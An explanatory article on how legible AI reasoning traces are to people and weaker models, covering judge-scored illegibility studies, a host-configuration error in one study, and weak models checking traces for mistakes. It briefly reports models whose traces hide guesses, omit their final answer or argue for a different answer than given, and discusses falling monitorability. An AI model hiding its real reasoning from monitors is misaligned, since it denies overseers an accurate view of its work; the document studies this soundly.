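# Legibility of reasoning traces in AI models and their usefulness to other models and to people

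## What reasoning traces are, who reads them and what legibility can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The trace can include calculations, false starts, checks and corrections, and on a hard problem it may be many times longer than the answer. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow and use a trace. The reader may be a person or another AI model, often a smaller and cheaper one.

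Developers train reasoning models mainly to get answers right, and it is unclear how well that training fits with producing traces that others can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial traces from 12 reasoning models and found a weak tendency for the more accurate models to leave less helpful traces. They did not settle whether accuracy and legibility conflict, or whether the models are less legible than they could be because nobody has trained them for it. The question is hard partly because "legibility" covers several properties, and the evidence differs from one to another.

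### From question to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. What a reasoning model has written in its trace therefore becomes input for the next step, much as written working helps a person do long division. The answer comes last, so it depends on both the question and the trace. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Reasoning models*, the company's models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem.

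Take a small piece of arithmetic: what remainder does 7^100 leave on division by 5? The number has 85 digits, but the answer, 1, takes only a few steps. Here are three invented traces that all reach it. The terse one is three words long:

> Fermat, so 1.

This appeals to Fermat's little theorem. If p is a prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. So 7^4 leaves 1, and because 100 is a multiple of 4, 7^100 leaves 1 as well. The thorough trace does without the theorem:

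> Dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 2^100. The successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and then the cycle repeats. Since 100 is 4 × 25, the hundredth remainder is the last of the four, so the answer is 1.

And the garbled one:

> seven two. wheel 2 4 3 1 wheel kettle. hundred sits flush, flush so. 1.

That last trace is only slightly exaggerated. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, in which the line "Ear illusions." appears shortly before a note about final code steps.

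Reasoning models develop their traces mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Under an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run in detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, started from a general language model and instructed it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared mathematical answers with known solutions, and a compiler ran code against test cases. Attempts earned one reward for a correct answer and another of equal weight for keeping to the format. The researchers put no constraint on the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what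 the model could find. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek gave its successor, DeepSeek-R1, extra training meant to fix this.

Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts at the remainder problem end in 1, and that all 16 keep to the format. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.75 and every correct attempt stands 0.25 above it. The update, a form of policy gradient, gives all 12 the same credit, whether the trace was terse, thorough or garbled. Sullivan and Koller put the point in a formula. Write x for the question, z for the trace, y for the correct answer and π for the probabilities that the model assigns. The expected reward is the average over questions of

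π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible trace, and a trace counts only through how probable it makes the right answer. The updates favour traces that lead the source model (the model that wrote them) to correct answers, so Sullivan and Koller slightly overstate the case when they describe the trace as under no optimisation pressure at all. The reward has no term for a different reader.

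### Who reads traces, and what they can see

The most obvious other reader is the user, who wants to know whether to trust the answer. Safety researchers also read traces for signs that a model is about to deceive its user or do something dangerous. Neither group can read tens of thousands of tokens for every request, and Roytburg and colleagues expect weaker, cheaper models to do much of the checking. Weaker models could also continue a task where a stronger one stopped, or reuse stored steps from an old trace on a new problem. Developers also use traces for distillation, which means training one model on text that another has written. DeepSeek-AI distilled several smaller models this way and released them publicly.

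How much of a trace outsiders can read depends on who publishes the model. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose trained parameters anyone can download, expose the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosting services can pass the raw trace on to their users, but OpenAI does not show users the raw traces of the models it hosts itself.

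Most closed models show less. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation, which covers Claude models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, lists no setting that returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers optional summaries, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of the Gemini models' "raw thoughts". Anthropic gives preventing misuse as its reason, and OpenAI gives safety as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

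A summary is a poor stand-in for the trace, because it can be clear even when the trace is confusing. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed raw DeepSeek-R1 traces to 25 people and summaries of such traces to another 25. Both groups rated on a five-point scale whether they could follow each step without confusion, and the first gave 3.46 and the second 4.54. For this reason Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison, and most of the published evidence also comes from open models. Developers can read the traces of their own systems. At Google DeepMind, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored the internal traces of two Gemini 2.5 models for *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, but outsiders cannot repeat that part of the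 study. Findings about open models may or may not carry over to the strongest closed ones, whose training is largely secret.

### Five questions in one word

The term "legibility" covers at least five different questions. The table illustrates them with expected but unmeasured answers for the three traces of the remainder problem.

| Question | Terse | Thorough | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text readable language? | Yes | Yes | No |
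| Can a weaker model continue from it? | Hardly | Yes | Possibly |
| Can a reader find its errors? | Only a reader who knows the theorem | Yes | No |
| Does training on such traces improve another model? | Probably little | Probably | Unknown |
| Does it report what determined the answer? | Unclear | Not necessarily | Possibly, in part |

Giving a weaker model half of each trace and having it finish the problem shows why the second row differs from the first. (Roytburg and colleagues call the success rate in this kind of test transfer utility.) Half of the terse trace is the name "Fermat", which is little help to a model that could not have solved the problem anyway. Half of the thorough trace includes the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1. Half of the garbled trace contains the same four digits in the right order, and a model might pick them up whatever surrounds them. There is some evidence that unreadable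 text can be useful. Sullivan and Koller report that Jose (2025) removed the illegible portions of reasoning traces and found that performance dropped considerably. However, that shows the text was useful to the model that wrote it, and a weaker model might not be able to use it.

A reader needs more from a trace to find errors in it than to continue from it. To tell whether "Fermat, so 1" or "Fermat, so 2" is right, a reader has to know the theorem and redo the calculation. If the thorough trace mistakenly gave the cycle as 2, 4, 1, the hundredth remainder would be the first in the cycle, since 100 is 3 × 33 + 1, and the answer would come out as 2. The reader could catch this mistake by doubling 4, which gives 8 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If the garbled trace had "hundred sits one over" in place of "hundred sits flush", a reader could guess at the meaning but could not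 say with any confidence that the claim was false.

Whether a trace is good training material is hard to judge by reading it. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on several kinds of trace. For three of the four, the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy, although people rated them the least interpretable. People gave the best ratings to traces that an algorithm had built to be correct by extracting the relevant facts from a passage, but these were among the worst for training. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same three researchers had given a reason to expect such a gap: this kind of training rewards the student model for reproducing the text, and rarely requires a trace to be correct or interpretable. That is why the terse trace is marked "probably little", which is a guess by analogy, and the garbled one "unknown".

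The last row concerns faithfulness, on which the most readable trace may do worst. Emmons and colleagues point out that on easy problems, such as the remainder problem, a trace may be a rationalisation after the fact. Suppose the source model would still answer 1 if the whole thorough trace were deleted, but deleting the four digits from the garbled trace would change the model's answer. Then the thorough trace played no part in producing the answer, while the garbled one contained some of the actual computation. Only an experiment on the source model, not careful reading, would reveal this. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that even when a trace does affect the outcome, its text only partly indicates which steps did so.

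### How earlier authors used the word

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used "legibility" in the sense of the third question. They called reasoning legible if it is "clear and easy to check", and made this precise with two conditions on a pair of models, a prover that writes solutions and a verifier that judges them. Completeness requires that the prover's solutions are correct and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that an adversarial prover of the same type writes to fool it. Real models satisfy both conditions only approximately. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly set aside how the prover arrived at its solution, so the thorough trace would count as legible under their definition even if it had no influence on the answer.

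Emmons and colleagues came closer to the first question by asking whether a person with the same language abilities as the user could follow the text. They had an AI model score this from 0 to 4. A trace that is confused or plainly wrong can still get full marks. They separately scored coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output, and they treated faithfulness as a third property that neither score measures. "Fermat, so 1" could earn a 4 for legibility, but its coverage score would depend on whether the user knows the theorem. The garbled trace could score low on legibility and high on coverage, because the rubric allows an unintelligible text full coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step.

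Jose also used an AI judge, which Roytburg and colleagues describe as looking for semantically meaningless text. Such a judge would presumably flag the garbled trace but not the other two. Bhambri and colleagues relied on human ratings of predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness. For "faithfulness", raters judged whether the reasoning has major gaps and whether it agrees with the facts in the given passage. A reader can judge both of those from the page, but not faithfulness in the sense of the fifth question, so the term can mislead anyone comparing studies.

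Roytburg and colleagues object that these definitions rely on strong AI judges or human annotators, and so may be poor measures of legibility to a cheap, weak reader. The objection is fair against three of the definitions but applies poorly to Kirchner and colleagues', because their verifiers were small models. Roytburg and colleagues' main measure addresses the second question, and they tested how well it predicts the answer to the third.

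DeepSeek-R1's results in three of these studies show how much the choice of definition matters. Emmons and colleagues' AI judge gave its traces 99.2% of the maximum legibility score. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated its traces the lowest of the four kinds compared. Roytburg and colleagues tested how well weaker models could continue from the traces of 12 models, and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 came third. The three studies used different problems, so their results are not strictly comparable. Even on the same problems, these results would not contradict each other, because each study measured something different.

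## Whether traces are written in readable language

Because traces are too long and numerous for people to check, researchers usually have another language model, the judge, grade their readability. The judge receives a trace and a prompt describing a scale, and returns a number, often with a short explanation. This costs little money, but it can go wrong in at least two ways. The judge may mark down text that is merely difficult, and the traces may come from a source model that was not running properly. Both problems affected the best-known study of readability.

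### Grading a trace

In that study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade traces for illegibility, from 1 for clear text to 8 or 9 for the worst. To find where illegible text begins, he also split traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) and had GPT-4o grade each chunk separately. A single grade for a whole trace cannot distinguish one that is slightly odd throughout from one that starts clear and turns into nonsense.

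The fragments below come from DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry question about how many organic products can form when bromobenzene with one deuterium atom (D, a heavy form of hydrogen) reacts with sodium amide.

| Score | Words from the chunk | What a reader can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products" | Ordinary prose |
| 3 | "So unless dimerization occurs. Wait, perhaps people are thinking" | Clipped, but a chemist can follow it |
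| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" | A stray word in a sentence that otherwise makes sense |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" | Some chemistry among unrelated words |

A chunk that scored 8 includes the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" but still reaches an answer. Jose considered text scoring above 5 hard to monitor, although even that text contains relevant words.

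The scale combines two defects, terseness and out-of-place words, in a single score. A score of 3 means the text is terse, but a reader who knows the subject can fill in what is missing. A score of 5 or higher means the text contains words that do not belong, such as "Sibelius" in reasoning about chemistry, and knowing the subject does not help the reader make sense of them. A mean score of 4 could therefore come from a model that is always terse, or from one that usually writes well but sometimes uses words that do not belong.

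### Jose's survey of 14 models

Jose ran 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The questions are normally multiple-choice, but he removed the answer choices to make them harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

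Every reasoning model Jose tested outside the Claude family sometimes wrote illegible stretches, then returned to clear prose for its answer. R1's traces had a mean score of 4.30. The Claude models wrote almost no illegible stretches, and neither did DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1 and R1-Zero. Traces tended to begin clearly and become less legible, and model size seemed to make little difference. Jose then tested whether the models used the illegible text, which matters only if they really write it.

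### The same code on a different host

Few researchers have the hardware to run R1 themselves, so most rent access from a hosting company, often through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Jose's requests for R1 went to a host called Targon.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reported running the same code with another host, Novita, because the published examples looked suspicious. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 writes fluently even on long, hard problems unless the host has set it up badly. When that happens, it occasionally produces "token soup", words and fragments that seem almost randomly chosen from the model's whole vocabulary. The "Olso, Mom likes y'all" passage looked like an example of this.

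The re-run kept Jose's settings of 100 GPQA questions, three attempts at each, and GPT-4o as the judge. An initial run split the requests between Novita and Microsoft's Azure, but Azure often returned an empty final answer, apparently because R1 reached its output limit while still writing its trace. The results here are from Novita only.

| R1 on GPQA-Diamond | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
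|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper reports that 29.4% of the traces scored 7 or more, but nostalgebraist counted 20.3% from Jose's files. The reason for the difference is unknown. In the Novita re-run, no trace scored above 5 and only three scored 5. GPT-4o's explanations for those three mention chemical notation, convoluted naming and repetition, which are signs of difficult text rather than gibberish.

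The fault probably lies with Targon, because Novita's R1 was both clearer and more accurate, and a badly configured server should not make a model better at science. The alternative is that Novita was secretly running a stronger model, though both hosts were supposed to be running the same one. Hosts often store a model's parameters at reduced precision to save memory, which can damage its output, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both used the same 8-bit format.

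The four-point rise in fully correct answers could be chance, given a few hundred answers per run, but the 11.5-point fall in wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance. Gibberish also tended to accompany wrong answers, which followed 42 of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more. On the questions where Targon's three traces averaged 7 or more, Targon's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison overstates Novita's advantage, because it selects the questions on which Targon had its worst runs, and a second attempt on any host would probably have gone better. The overall figures do not have this problem.

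Jose's report that R1 always returned to legible text fits less well with the explanation that Targon's server was producing stray tokens. If it was, some final answers should have been garbled too, as nostalgebraist had seen on other badly configured hosts. The obvious comparison would be with an official DeepSeek deployment, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) supports the re-run in two ways. Bernick also ran Jose's code on R1 and found no garbled text, with a highest score of 5. Bernick then had GPT-4o regrade Jose's original R1 traces, and the scores were much the same, so a change in the judge does not explain the difference. However, both replications used Novita as the host, so they are not independent in that respect.

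The other evidence comes from Emmons and colleagues, whose judge gave every R1 trace at least 2 out of 4 for legibility. They graded only traces that led to correct answers. The same filter would have removed much of the gibberish in Jose's data, but probably not all of it. Of Targon's 60 worst traces, 18 led to answers that were at least partly right, about one in ten of all such answers. If R1 normally wrote like that, Emmons and colleagues should have seen some of it.

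In a reply under nostalgebraist's post, Jose agreed that bad deployments had contaminated his results and that his paper did not support some of its claims. He had noticed that some hosts returned no illegible traces, but he had excluded them because they were labelled as serving R1 at reduced precision. He may therefore have excluded the hosts that worked. He wrote that he should have run capability tests on the hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

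He thought that some results might survive, including his evidence that models get some use out of illegible text and the results for the Qwen models. He believed the Qwen results were less sensitive to the choice of host, though he was not confident of this. Bernick's work supports him on QwQ, at least in the scores, because GPT-4o judged the traces from a re-run about as illegible as the originals, or possibly more so. The R1-Zero result remains unsettled, and checking it would take a lot of hardware because hosting services no longer offer the model.

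### What the judge was reacting to

QwQ's text may not be gibberish, despite its high illegibility scores. Bernick searched QwQ's traces for particular features and checked whether GPT-4o's explanations complained about them. QwQ often switches into Chinese. Traces with more than 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, and GPT-4o often cited the switch as a reason. But when Bernick had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, translate a random sample of the foreign-language passages and assess them in context, it judged almost all of them coherent, so a reader who knows both languages could have followed the reasoning.

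QwQ's traces are full of phrases such as "Wait, maybe I messed up", and traces with more of them were also more likely to get high scores. GPT-4o's explanations often mentioned backtracking or confusion. A trace full of second thoughts may be tedious to read, but a reader can still see what the model is doing, and passages expressing doubt about a step may be the most useful part for someone looking for errors. Repetition was not associated with higher scores.

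These are correlations, and hard questions may well produce all three: long traces, more Chinese and more doubt. We therefore can't tell from Bernick's figures how much QwQ's mean would drop if the judge ignored language and hesitation. But the figures do show that a score of 6 or 7 is weak evidence of nonsense unless someone has looked at the text. Jose, too, had heard from others that his judge gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, but he thought this was a smaller problem than the faulty host.

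Judges also disagree with each other. Bernick gave the same QwQ traces and prompt to several other models, and their scores differed substantially. GPT-4o was consistent with itself on the R1 traces, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

One possible remedy is to use several judges. *CLORE* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning more efficient, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each estimate what percentage of a trace was "illegible or task-irrelevant", then averaged their estimates. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks, but it leaves any bias that all three share. The prompt also counts irrelevant digressions along with corrupted text, so a model could improve its result by staying on topic without writing more readable sentences.

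### What a coverage score adds

A judge's scores are easier to interpret when each one measures something narrow, so it helps that Emmons and colleagues scored legibility and coverage separately. Their prompt includes worked examples about a right triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
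| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Full calculation, naming Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Clouds in the shape of 3^2+4^2, and a bird singing about 5 | 2 | 2 |

Both traces in the first two rows get 0 for legibility, but coverage shows that one is nonsense and the other is a sound argument in the wrong language. Jose's single number could not separate these cases, which is much of the problem with QwQ's scores. The sentence in the third row is clear but skips a step, as "Fermat, so 1" does. It doesn't explain how the sides of the triangle lead to the number 25.

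Emmons and colleagues give complete reasoning in German a score of 0 because they assumed that the first person to monitor a trace is the one who wrote the prompt, and they wanted to flag unexpected changes of language as anomalies. Bernick wanted a measure that separates language switching from incoherence, because a multilingual person or a model could still read the trace. The disagreement is about who the reader is. A German trace is useless to an English-speaking user but may be as good as English for an AI monitor. Emmons and colleagues admit that their rule could fail on tasks such as translation, where another language belongs in the trace.

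Five models were scored for legibility and coverage on hard questions from GPQA and three other benchmarks. Mean legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and mean coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge's deductions for legibility were usually for circular or convoluted reasoning, or for DeepSeek R1 switching to Chinese.

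A trace written in flawless English can still leave gaps in the reasoning behind an answer. In some cases the final answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b appeared nowhere in its trace. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, or claimed to remember an intermediate result from a textbook. Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally argued for one solution and then gave a completely different one.

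To check for bias, Emmons and colleagues replaced their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and saw no substantial difference. The mean scores were close, but both judges found most traces readable, so the relevant comparison is how far the scores fell short of 100%. For legibility, that shortfall more than doubled with Flash, from 0.8 to 2.2 points for R1 and from 2.7 to 6.4 for Qwen3. The two judges are also from the same model family, so this is a fairly weak test.

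Coverage also depends on what the judge already knows. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a strong judge may consider a missing step too obvious to write down, even if a weaker reader would need it.

Other researchers have combined the two scores. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a study of training that restores monitorability after a model's reasoning has become compressed, they used the same prompts with a newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, and calculated

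M = √(L × C)

where L is legibility and C is coverage. A trace that scores 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage gets 0 overall, where an ordinary average would give it 2, so fluent writing cannot make up for missing content. But German reasoning and random letters both get 0 again, so the separate scores are still worth reporting. The researchers also plotted coverage against the length of the trace, since a longer trace has more room to include the necessary steps.

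### Newer and closed models

The problem with R1 does not explain the strange traces from OpenAI's models. METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, have both observed them, and Bernick quotes "parted disclaim marinade" as an example. OpenAI runs these models itself, so a careless third-party host is an unlikely cause. The text also differs from R1's in that published samples from OpenAI's models repeat a few words, such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions", while R1's garbled text seems to draw on its whole vocabulary. Nostalgebraist, who doubted the R1 results from the start, accepts that the OpenAI cases are real.

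Outsiders cannot work out how common these strange passages are without access to a random sample of raw traces, because the examples that reach the public are ones somebody found striking. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agreed that "the weirdness is real" but thought the examples in circulation were still cherry-picked.

Based on its own tests, Anthropic reported "some increase in illegible thinking relative to other recent models" in Claude Sonnet 5, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*. It said the text is generally not inscrutable, but some passages are so compressed that they are rather hard to follow, as it had also found with Claude Mythos Preview. This sounds closer to 3 than to 7 on Jose's scale, but it is still a change from his finding that earlier Claude models wrote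 clearly throughout.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three publish some evidence on legibility, but they define and measure it differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

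Neither of those warnings is necessarily about readability. OpenAI also says that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any trace, and a model that leaves more of its reasoning unwritten can produce a trace that is clear but less informative. A more direct hint about readability is that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents prints "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from their traces. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI added them because the originals were hard to read.

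They recommend that developers publish a mean legibility score on the 0–4 scale for several types of task, using a judge calibrated against human ratings. They had earlier proposed measuring the share of tokens that count as human language. The change makes sense because "parted disclaim marinade" consists entirely of English words and could pass the earlier test.

### What a sound measurement needs

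The mistake over R1 would have been fairly easy to catch. Before grading any traces, a researcher can run the hosted model on a standard benchmark and compare its accuracy with the developer's published figure. Jose's own accuracy figures would not have worked for this, because he had removed the answer choices, which made GPQA harder than the usual version. He would have needed a separate run with the choices left in. It also helps to use more than one host and to record the host, parameter precision and temperature for each trace. Some of Jose's data lacked a record of the host. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and Jose remembered that lowering it made illegible text rarer, so two researchers using the same model and host could still get different results if their temperatures differed.

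Capability checks also need to cover traces that stop too early. Azure's empty answers would have counted as failures of reasoning if nostalgebraist had looked only at the accuracy figures. Reporting legibility separately for right and wrong answers would also be useful, because people who read traces to find mistakes will spend much of their time on the wrong ones. Emmons and colleagues had a good reason to leave out wrong answers, since a model may write confusedly about a problem that is too hard for it, whatever its usual style.

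Emmons and colleagues tuned their judge's prompt using one chemistry trace that a person had judged clear and complete. They damaged the trace by hand to different degrees and revised the prompt until the scores matched what they expected. To test the judge, they then automatically damaged many real traces by encoding them, translating them into an invented language, replacing words with nonsense or imitating the odd style of OpenAI's models. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, while the undamaged originals stayed near 100%. So the judge gives low scores to severely damaged traces and high scores to most correct reasoning on hard questions.

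The cases in between have caused trouble: coherent Chinese, dense chemical notation, long stretches of second thoughts, and the compressed passages that Anthropic describes. A judge needs to be tested on these by comparing its ratings with those of people who can read the text. A layperson might mark down chemical notation for the same reason GPT-4o did, so the raters should include chemists for the chemistry and Chinese speakers for the Chinese. The test should also include some passages that are grammatical and full of the right terms but mean nothing, because a judge that has learned to accept difficult text may accept those too.

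## Whether weaker models and people can find mistakes by reading a trace

A readable trace can still be wrong. Checkability is how reliably a reader can tell a correct trace from an incorrect one. It matters most to anyone who reads a trace to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Continuing a trace and checking it

A trace can be easy to continue and hard to check. Suppose that a trace for the remainder problem (7^100 divided by 5) begins like this:

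> 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 2^100. I remember that 2^50 leaves 4.

A weaker model can finish from here, because 4 × 4 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But the trace includes no support for the claim about 2^50. If the trace had contained 3 instead of 4, the same model would have squared 3, got 9 and answered 4, and nothing would have looked odd. To catch the mistake, a reader has to work out the remainder for 2^50 independently, which is about as hard as the original problem.

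A trace can also be easy for people to check even though part of it is useless to another model. For example, a trace might spend its first half estimating how many digits 7^100 has, then give up and note that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, 7^100 ends in 1. A model that had to continue from the first half would get nothing useful from it, but anyone who can multiply by 7 can check the whole argument.

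Transfer utility measures only how well weaker models continue from a trace, and Roytburg and colleagues calculate it from traces that reached the right answer. They ran a separate experiment to test whether it also predicts how well a weak model can spot wrong traces.

### Misses and false alarms

A reader who flags suspicious traces can fail by missing a wrong trace or by flagging a correct one. Recall is the share of wrong traces that the reader flags, and precision is the share of flagged traces that really are wrong. Suppose that 20 traces out of 100 are wrong, and a reader flags 30, of which 15 are wrong. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, and precision is 15/30, or 50%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

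F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which here is 0.60.

Precision depends on the mix of traces as well as on the reader. This reader wrongly flags 15 of the 80 correct traces. If half of the 100 traces were wrong and the reader flagged correct and wrong traces at the same rates as before, precision would rise to 80%. With that even mix, flagging every trace without reading it would give an F1 of 0.67, so a middling F1 may reflect no skill.

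### Weak models as checkers

Roytburg and colleagues used three small models as checkers: Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each checker received a problem and a complete trace, and had to reply YES if the reasoning was fully correct or NO if it found any mistake. The prompt required exactly one word, so the checker could not write out its own working.

Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors and came from problems that most of the source models had failed. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took a correct trace, inserted one subtle mistake and carried it through to a wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues discarded an edited trace if its length had changed by more than 15%, its final answer had not changed, or it contained giveaway words such as "incorrect".

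They then compared the ranking of source models by transfer utility with their ranking by how well the checker did on their traces. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. These are the results for Phi-3-Mini on competition mathematics (MATH), law-school logic puzzles (LSAT) and graduate science questions (GPQA):

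| Task and errors | Mean F1 | Correlation with recall | With precision | With F1 | With F1, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MATH, natural | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT, inserted | 0.35 | −0.32 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA, inserted | 0.27 | −0.36 | 0.77 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
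| GPQA, natural | 0.23 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

The MATH results are the best evidence that traces which help a weak model continue the reasoning also help it check for mistakes. But a correlation of 0.90 reflects only the order of the models, so it can be high even when the differences between them are small. With inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini's precision ranged only from 0.86 to 1.00, so it raised few false alarms on any model's traces. With natural errors, precision ranged more widely, from 0.72 to 0.95, but controlling for length cut the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48. Each correlation is also based on only about 11 source models.

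The kind of error can greatly affect how well Phi-3-Mini finds mistakes. Its F1 on traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model in the study, was 0.83 with inserted errors but only 0.47 with natural ones. Recall fell from 0.77 to 0.35, so Phi-3-Mini missed about two-thirds of the naturally wrong traces. On traces from Kimi-K2, which had the highest transfer utility on MATH, F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.80.

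Roytburg and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (0.63 on natural errors) to the smaller model's more legible traces. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of the MATH problems, so the ones it failed were probably unusually hard, and a small checker would have trouble finding the mistakes however clearly the trace was written. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty confounds comparisons on natural errors, so they also included inserted errors.

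But inserted errors may be easier to find in long traces. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 tend to restate and recheck their steps, and Gemini was instructed to leave everything but the error unchanged. If a trace calculates a number three times and Gemini alters only one result, the checker can notice the inconsistency without doing any mathematics. A naturally wrong trace is more likely to repeat its mistake consistently. Comparing edited traces with and without such repetition would show how much of the correlation this explains.

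### When the checker lacks the knowledge or the skill

On GPQA, no positive relation between transfer utility and checking remained for any of the three checkers after controlling for length. For example, Kimi-K2's traces had the highest transfer utility of the 11 models on these questions, but Phi-3-Mini and OLMo-3-7B caught none of its naturally wrong traces.

Roytburg and colleagues explain this as a "domain competence barrier". A small model can redo the arithmetic in a MATH trace, but it cannot tell from a chemistry trace whether a claimed reaction occurs. The claim may still help the model continue, as "2^50 leaves 4" did, because continuing only requires accepting it.

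Missing facts could plausibly explain why Phi-3-Mini overlooks errors in GPQA traces, but LSAT logic puzzles contain all the facts needed to solve them, and it still caught only 24% to 42% of the errors inserted there, compared with at least 70% on MATH. It evidently also has trouble with long chains of logic. Giving the checker a page of relevant, accurate science with each GPQA trace could help separate the two problems. If missing facts are the main one, recall should improve a lot.

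On the LSAT set, Llama-3.2-1B flagged 72% of the wrong traces from Gemma-3-12B when errors were inserted, but only 11% of the traces it flagged were wrong. Those figures are possible only if correct traces outnumbered wrong ones by more than five to one, so the low F1 scores on that set are partly due to that imbalance. If the ratio also varied between source models, that would explain some of the differences in precision.

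Phi-3-Mini detected natural LSAT errors with an F1 above 0.96 in traces from Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Its F1 was only 0.13 and 0.23 on traces from the two Gemma models, which averaged about 700 tokens. Roytburg and colleagues capped generation at 8,192 tokens. If some of the long traces were counted as wrong because they hit the cap before reaching an answer, a checker could have spotted them by their missing endings.

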